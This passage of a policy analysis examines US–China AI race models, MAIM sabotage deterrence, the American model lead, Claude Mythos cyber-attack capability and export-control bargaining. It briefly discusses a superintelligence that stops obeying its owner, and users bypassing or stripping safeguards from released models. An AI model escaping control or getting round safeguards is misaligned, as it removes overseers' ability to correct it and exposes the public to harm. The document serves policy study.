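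Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both countries behaved the same way. Under the paper's formulas, with technological uncertainty set low, a laggard that races against a careful frontrunner raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. It will choose not to race only if it thinks the catastrophe would be at least 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. For evenly matched countries, the figure is 1.6. The frontrunner, by contrast, will be careful even against a racing laggard once it thinks the catastrophe would be about as bad as winning would be good. A large lead can thus make the frontrunner more cautious and the laggard more reckless, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

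The leader can reduce the temptation by making defeat less damaging. If the loser kept 30% of the value of a safe win, the laggard's threshold would fall from 3.7 to about 2.3. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising similarly recommended a prior agreement to respect other states' autonomy.

Roussel and colleagues present their model as support for a moratorium on superintelligence, but when both countries "pause" in the model, one of them still wins the race, and does so safely. Their results therefore apply better to careful development than to a ban. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

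### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two main premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these premises should also expect the dangers of war, loss of control, and a concentration of power at home.

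A rival that believed the premises would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to beat. The project might stay secret, but its buildings, energy use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or China might think it could win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security might stop China from keeping up by stealing American research, but that would give it more reason to attack.

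The argument about awareness is a little too simple, because the premises make an attack more tempting but not inevitable. China could take AI seriously enough to compete without believing that AI would defeat nuclear deterrence, which many specialists also doubt. China would then race but have little reason to attack. An attack on American territory would also immediately risk nuclear war, while the American advantage would still be uncertain.

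Katzke and Futerman make a stronger argument about the severity of losing control. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces would be a mortal threat to its owner if it stopped obeying. They think loss of control would also be more likely, because only very fast progress could keep rivals from catching up, and fast progress leaves little time to develop safeguards. That is convincing for a close race, but a country that was a year ahead could spend some of that time on safety if it knew how long its lead was and was willing to give part of it up.

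The few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one, and a project run quickly and in secret would escape most public oversight. This danger is a good reason for Americans to hesitate, but it may not deter China's leaders. They run a one-party state and might see more concentrated power as a benefit, unless they feared the people running the project. A trust dilemma requires both countries to prefer mutual restraint, and this danger may influence only the United States.

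#### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They argue on similar grounds that an agreement could survive even if verification were far from perfect.

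However, those payoffs make being left behind only slightly worse than a mutual race, even though their premises treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst-case outcome. If the payoff for being left behind were −100, a country would need to be about 93% sure that its rival wouldn't race. The figure would be lower if a mutual race were also disastrous, as they believe, but a treaty would probably still need much better monitoring than their table implies.

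Katzke and Futerman expect monitoring to be feasible because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Knowing what happens inside is harder, since companies can use the same kind of data centre for ordinary commercial models. Katzke and Futerman accept that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

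### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any attempt at AI dominance before it succeeds, and that the threat of sabotage could deter the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

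Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists what a trailing country might do, from cyberattacks and cutting cables to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a continent. He thinks the milder measures are much more likely.

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, so they should make the process more predictable. They want governments to discuss what would provoke an attack, escalate in steps, and accept some inspection. They also advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This last recommendation creates a security problem, because rival hackers who can disrupt a data centre may also be able to steal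 the model.

#### Seeing the threat and drawing the line

One objection to MAIM is that a country may not know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments can't observe a rival's progress as reliably as MAIM requires, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether they would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes every AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a country that has threatened to attack at a certain point has more reason to act on a false alarm, because it would lose credibility by holding back.

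Choosing the threshold is just as difficult. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the point at which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. They also say vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly what they mean.

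But a company can hand over its research to AI one task at a time, which is harder to recognize than a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid. Delaney points out that the leading country could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. He also thinks early, limited sabotage could show the leader what its rival won't tolerate. This seems the best answer to the problem, but it works only if the leader interprets the sabotage correctly.

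#### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, doubt that MAIM would deter a determined country. They argue that the country would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting the project would still be expensive, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal the country's intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to delay a rival, which is a smaller achievement than deterring one.

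Escalation is the most serious concern. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing but warn that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear line an attacker has to cross. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison is unfair because sabotage prevents a threat instead of avenging an attack, and works even if the victim doesn't know who did it. An anonymous attack could still start a war if the victim blamed the wrong country.

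Delaney sees about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he estimates a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as a prediction, and about a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. These figures are one analyst's judgments, but they show that the most dangerous outcome needn't be much less likely than success.

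### How fear of a lead could start a war

In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the scenario by Pavel and colleagues, China turns to force because it fears a permanent American lead. AGI development halts, so the dominance China feared never arrives. Using force could be rational from China's point of view even if its fear was mistaken. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders count permanent subordination as a loss of 100 and a limited war as a loss of 30. They would prefer war if they thought subordination was more than 30% likely and that war would prevent it. The true chance might be 5%, but they would act on their own estimate, as players did in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise.

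A preventive attack on a nuclear power is still a desperate choice. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and Delaney notes that China might expect to copy American advances quickly. A Chinese government confident of catching up would have much less reason to fight, but American success in stopping leaks and smuggling could remove that confidence.

The United States could promise not to use superintelligence to overthrow China's government, but it could break its word once it had the advantage. Delaney suggests that the developers build the promise into the AI by specifying that it must not help to overthrow foreign governments or let anyone build a replacement without this rule. China would then have to verify that the developers had done this, and the United States might not want to bind itself that tightly.

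In her paper for Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster AGI development could make the rivalry more stable. That might be right if rapid progress soon showed both governments that their worst fears were exaggerated. Until then, however, faster progress would give a frightened government less time to check its estimates.

### Preparing to ride out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They want it to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They draw on the Cold War, when strategic developments helped to stabilise the nuclear rivalry. A second-strike capability was stabilising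 because a country that could absorb an attack had less need to strike first.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this strategy raises B, the payoff for coming second. In the first table, B was 2 and both countries raced. If resilience raised B above 6 for both, the gain from accelerating alone would fall below the cost of 1, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. In a paper on AI risk management, RAND researchers make the related suggestion that resilience could help a country that lost the initial sprint pull ahead later.

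But Frelinger and Mueller give advice only to the United States, and American resilience would do little to calm China. It might even alarm Chinese leaders, because a country that can withstand sabotage is better placed to pursue dominance. AGI Rideout also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's AI projects staying vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances to the other side. That combination seems better suited to the problem, although the assurances would be as hard to enforce as any other promise about superintelligence.

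### What the models leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the dangers, but disagreement alone can start a race. Suppose the United States believes the shared cost is 3 and China believes it is 1. The United States would hold back if China did, but China would accelerate regardless, so the United States would do best to accelerate too. Convincing only one government that superintelligence is dangerous might therefore not prevent a race.

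The models also include only two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. But American companies make many of the decisions about how fast to develop AI, and Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party facing an election may care more about short-term results than about the country's long-term interests. They also expect additional competitors to make restraint harder. Countries that supply chips or chipmaking equipment could make restraint easier by withholding supplies from anyone who broke an agreement.

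The models by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues both end when one country succeeds. If the other country could build its own system a few months later, winning would be worth less than the payoffs imply. The models also don't cover what happens when the winner starts making demands. Any gain from dictating to others is already included in the payoffs, so the models can't test whether the loser would obey. A modeller who expected the loser to refuse would set A and B closer together, which alone could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

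## What the present AI competition shows

The United States has the best AI models, and Chinese models are usually four to ten months behind. Neither country has AGI in the sense used in the scenarios, but the American lead is the closest observable parallel to one country reaching AGI first. It offers some evidence on when AGI might arrive, how long a lead lasts, what a government can do with a lead, and whether that government controls the companies that produced it.

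### Forecasts of different milestones

People who run AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner than outside forecasters do, partly because they are forecasting something easier to achieve. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said it could arrive in two to three years. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he thought in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he suggested around 2030. He has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

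Another DeepMind co-founder, Shane Legg, defines "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder. Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In September, Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Digg reported in November that he had provisionally raised this to 65%.

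The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be on sale, and most of the expert panel must agree that it exists. In April and May, the median expert on the panel gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected it in 2047.

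The experts' forecast is later than it sounds because it assumes that AGI comes this century. They gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 on that assumption, which falls to about 20% when the chance that it doesn't come this century is included. By the same rough calculation, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

Legg and the panel could both be right. An AI that does what most people can do might still be worse than a very good tax lawyer, or cost too much to replace one. But the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

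Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have recently claimed that AGI already exists, and Legg called this premature. If American companies can't agree on whether they have crossed the threshold, Beijing is unlikely to accept an American announcement that the race is over.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the American lead by taking a Chinese model's test scores and checking when an American model first did equally well. If the American model did so eight months earlier, the lead is eight months. China may take more or less time than that to catch up.

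Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so in that narrow sense the United States is the clear leader. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's report had put the model roughly level with current American ones, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes.

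The choice of test explains some of this difference. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher who found that the American lead was nearly twice as long on private tests as on public ones, whose questions anyone can read. Chinese developers may be training their models towards the public questions, possibly without realising it.

Other estimates cover only hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute published one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI published another in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The leading open-weight models they tested are Chinese.

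| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and best American | About 8 months |
| Tveit Ihle, public tests, before mid-June 2026 | Chinese and American | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle, private tests, before mid-June 2026 | Chinese and American | 8 to 10 months |
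| UK AISI, hacking, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models | 6 to 7 months |

Percentage gaps between models are hard to interpret because two models can score close together on an easy test and far apart on a hard one. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June. On one set of coding tasks, the Chinese developer Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 81 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85, but on longer projects GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Claude scored 26. The result on longer projects would matter more to a country hoping to automate research.

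Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows that the gap between Chinese and American models can vary by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. But it was well behind in a joint British and American test of hacking the same month, so the headline was wrong about a skill that matters much more to a military planner.

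All these comparisons could also understate the American lead, because they mostly cover models that companies have released. A laboratory may have a better model that only its staff can use.

### Why so much more compute buys only a few months

The United States leads China by far more in computing power than in models. Anthropic cites figures, drawn from an analysis of product plans, that put Huawei's expected yearly output of computing power at a few per cent of Nvidia's. These figures leave out the American chips that Chinese developers already own or rent. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its controls.

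Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet in June 2026, Zhipu released a model that matched the scores of a Western model released about four months earlier.

The lag is surprisingly short given the difference in compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two years to match what the leader can do today. The actual lag is well under a year. This may be partly because the leader uses much of its compute to serve customers and run experiments that fail, while a follower can concentrate on methods known to work. Chinese companies also have very good researchers, but they get help from American chips and models too.

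Some of those chips arrive illegally. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance also train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close the gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

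Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is harder to stop at a border. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, and it has accused Moonshot of running such an operation. In September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It is uncertain how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise it, and a model trained only on another's answers would struggle to beat the original at anything, yet Kimi K3 did so in web design.

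Open weights then spread the results to everyone else. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. American companies also use the Chinese models. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built its own model on top of one because this was much cheaper. The US government can restrict what Anthropic or OpenAI sells, but it can't recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

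### Whether the lead is growing

Recent measurements differ on whether the American lead is growing. CAISI's data show a widening gap, while data from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis show a steady one. UK AISI found that open models had narrowed the gap in hacking from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, projected in November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months as export controls and action against distillation took effect.

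Some of the confusion comes from release dates, because the gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows again when an American company responds. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, so whether China appeared to be catching up or falling behind depended on the month of measurement. Since 2023, the gap has averaged seven months and has never been less than four, which looks more like China following at a fairly steady distance than catching up or falling further behind.

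Even a stable gap would become more valuable if progress sped up, so it matters whether AI is already accelerating AI research. The evidence is mixed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have said their models are accelerating their research and development. Google DeepMind, also at the frontier, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress.

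These positions conflict less than they seem to. A model can save a programmer hours every day without making the next model arrive sooner if the laboratory is waiting for chips or for the results of long experiments. Companies also benefit from telling investors that their products speed up research.

A speed-up would widen the American lead only if it helped American companies more than Chinese ones. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories already use American models in their own research. They also have their own models, which most estimates place less than a year behind American ones. Feedback of the kind in Sytsma's economic model could still produce a runaway lead if the newest AI models were much better researchers than those from six months earlier, but the gaps measured so far can be explained without it.

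### Claude Mythos as a small test

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find flaws in software without human help and combine several into an attack. No Chinese company appeared to have this capability. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

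The partners benefited quickly. With the model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had in an average month of 2025. Chinese specialists also noticed, and one wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun".

Freely available models had not closed the gap by late June, at least for the most serious kind of attack. Some observers thought they had, and Uren (2026) argued this in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models managed to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

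The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, had reached only step 11 on average. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

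Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. By Barry's estimate, it is 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking, and in October it was still the best open model on Epoch AI's index. If Mythos Preview's advantage followed the usual pattern, it lasted about half a year. It might have lasted longer if the jump was unusually large, or less time if a Chinese laboratory had a better model that it hadn't released.

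A rival can still do damage without matching the leader. In a report listed under Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. This is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, because the fix shows the attacker where to look. A leader that uses better AI to repair software faster also gives rivals with weaker AI more fixes to study, which complicates the idea of a purely defensive lead.

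#### What Washington did with it

The US government's most visible use of this lead was to cut off foreign nationals' access to two American models. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general model in the same class as Mythos, along with a restricted version called Mythos 5. Within days, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* describes this as a major escalation, because earlier controls had covered chips and tools, not the use of AI itself.

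The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reports.

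This showed that the United States could deny its best AI to the whole world at very short notice, which is the power that "The New '90s" gives it. But as Anthropic understood it, the government acted because it feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It did not use the order to demand anything from Beijing or any ally. American customers also lost access, so carrying out the same threat in a dispute over trade or defence would harm them too.

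Customers also had an alternative. The day after the order, Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 at less than a tenth of Fable 5's price. An ally facing a cut-off could comply or use a model about four months behind that Washington couldn't switch off. That model would probably be good enough for most office work, but an ally might make a concession to keep the better one for finding flaws in its power grid before an attacker did. A lead of this size is therefore likely to give the most leverage in cybersecurity and other fields where second-best AI can leave a country exposed.

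### Who has conceded what

Bargaining between the United States and China has so far depended more on who controls scarce supplies than on who has the better AI models. In April 2025, China answered new American tariffs by requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which go into cars, aircraft and weapons. Foreign manufacturers soon ran short. In June, after talks in London, China agreed to approve more exports, and the United States lifted restrictions it had recently placed on chip-design software.

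In July 2025, the US government also reversed its three-month-old ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Lutnick linked that decision to the agreement on magnets. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. They evidently saw a disadvantage in depending on American hardware, even when it was available.

A second confrontation followed in October 2025, when China announced much wider controls on rare earths. At a meeting in South Korea that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States cut some tariffs and, also for a year, suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. In December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

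Both sides gave something up, but the country ahead in AI made concessions on the controls that protect its lead. It had better models throughout and still faced a shortage of magnets. The H200 decision was separate from the truce and also served Nvidia's interests, so Chinese pressure doesn't explain all of it. Still, these episodes are evidence that leading in AI doesn't automatically give a country leverage over other matters. A much more capable AI might help find substitutes for rare earths, but building mines and refineries would take longer than a seven-month lead.

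American pressure on Chinese developers has also had limited results. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its list of restricted companies in January 2025, and 17 months later Zhipu released the best open model in the world. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since threatened sanctions against any company found to have stolen intellectual property. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks a ban would badly damage the international ambitions of Zhipu and Moonshot, which both lose money. The power behind such a threat comes from the size of the American market and financial system, so Washington could make the same threat even if its models were second-best.

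### Private companies and the American state

Several private companies hold the American lead, and in 2026 one of them, Anthropic, came into open conflict with the government. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist due to take effect later that year. The government was therefore preparing to cut itself off from a leading supplier of the technology that is supposed to give it an advantage over other states.

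In the June dispute, Anthropic obeyed the order and switched the models off, though it said that a narrow way around one safeguard didn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Two days earlier it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, but it complained that this order did not follow principles of fair and fact-based regulation.

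The two disputes suggest that Washington finds it easier to stop a company from selling AI than to make it supply AI for a purpose the company opposes. The power to block sales is enough to deny models to other countries. Using the models to disable a rival's command system would require the power to make a company supply them, along with engineers willing to do the work. A determined government could turn to a different company, pass a law or take control of a laboratory, but each would take time or disrupt the research that produced the lead.

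Companies also influence how fast frontier AI advances. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the release of frontier models without pausing it, and Legg thought the idea worth considering. If American companies did this and Chinese companies did not, the measured lead would shrink without any decision by the US government.

China's control over its developers doesn't extend to model weights they have already published. Neither the company nor the Chinese state can take the weights back, and users can remove the model's safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in their tests. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves. That would make it easier for Beijing to decide who gets Chinese AI, but it would also remove one of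 the main reasons foreign customers choose it.

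## Why policymakers might welcome a national lead, and the case against

American officials often say that the United States must win the AI race, but they rarely say what it should then require of other countries. Most seem to want the industries, jobs and military strength that come with the best technology. They can want all of that without wanting to dictate to other states, and few openly endorse using AGI to do so.

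### What American leaders have asked for

President Trump makes the boldest claims. In July 2026 he said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In September he said "whoever wins AI wins", according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He didn't explain in either statement what the winner gets, though he usually talks about the economy. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he credited AI with "extraordinary prosperity and growth", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

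He now uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, which can be misleading. He told the UN General Assembly in September that he prefers the word to "artificial intelligence", according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. When he calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he means that it leads in today's AI, not that it has a system that far outperforms people in every field or that it plans to rule the world with one.

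Official documents describe how to win the race to AGI in more detail than what to do afterwards. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*), but its recommendation doesn't cover using AGI against anyone. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the administration has also announced that it seeks "global AI dominance". This may not mean world domination in Bostrom's sense, since American officials also use "energy dominance" to mean producing and exporting a lot of energy.

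The clearest call for dominance through AGI is *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president published in January 2025 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It promises "dominance for the next century" and recommends several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, including an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge. The National Security Council would prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that rivals had turned into weapons against the United States.

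Even this memo is mostly about the economy. It compares AGI with electrification and digitisation, which the United States led without making other countries obey it, and its attack options cover only hostile AI systems. It also predicted that the next level of AGI would arrive in 2025, which would leave little time. Two months after the memo, Schmidt co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicts that rivals would sabotage any such bid for dominance.

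Other advisers want an advantage without relying entirely on AGI. In *Import AI 473*, Clark summarises a RAND paper on how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage when nobody knows how superintelligence will develop. RAND recommends spending money now to keep the country's options open, a strategy it calls "Freedom of Action".

### Denying the lead to an authoritarian rival

A common argument for an American lead is that China would do worse things with one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the fear that an authoritarian state with a decisive strategic advantage could spread human-rights abuses, abolish free elections and make its control over people permanent. This fear is reasonable given how the Chinese government uses technology against its own citizens. Anthropic wants democracies to lead so that they can shape the rules.

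But a country may only need to stay close to its rival to avoid being dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability and suggest that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one that is only slightly behind. They add that losing the race is much less frightening if no decisive advantage is available, because the other countries could resist the winner together and catch up in time.

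Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could answer that a rival one level ahead this month might be 15 levels ahead by the end of the year, so it would be safer to aim for first place. That would be a good argument if American racing had no effect on China. But if it makes China more likely to race, it increases the risk of China pulling far ahead, which it was meant to reduce.

#### Whether China is in the race

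In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in Chinese public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment and the concentration of resources. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats, though they accept that some of the people involved believe what they say.

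Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued in 2025 that no real AGI race was under way, because governments were putting little money into the most advanced models, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and many leading models had open weights. Some of this evidence has since weakened. Washington briefly cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, and Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their models private. But Washington has also allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach AGI will rule the rest.

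China has no obvious programme, which suggests that the United States can still influence what China decides, although a secret one may exist.

### Writing the rules

Another argument is that the leading country gets to set the rules for everyone. A government might welcome that because its own companies would already comply, or because it has safety standards it wants others to adopt.

The United States, the current leader, mostly wants to prevent international rules. At the APEC summit, Trump said the country opposes and won't allow "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumed Washington would want an international safety regime once it was ahead, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned.

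This could change under another president. Washington is also open to some kinds of commitment. Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But an accord among American companies doesn't cover anyone else, and China is making its own offer. Xi Jinping has called for a "symphony of international cooperation" and proposed that the BRICS countries share open-source AI and a cloud platform. A country with slightly worse models could end up writing more of the rules simply because it made a proposal.

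### Bargaining from strength

Supporters of a lead also expect it to bring better deals. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China terms once an American victory was certain. But a government may lose interest in a deal once it is ahead, since the country that is behind usually has more reason to want one. Before his September summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he rejected cooperation on the technology after the summit, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

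*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for a leading country restraining itself (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). At the September summit, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in China, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

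These agreements are weak evidence of American leverage. No written statement from the talks included the promise about military decisions, and the promise applies equally to both sides. Xi had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons to President Biden in 2024, so China may have agreed because it already held this view.

### Preventing war

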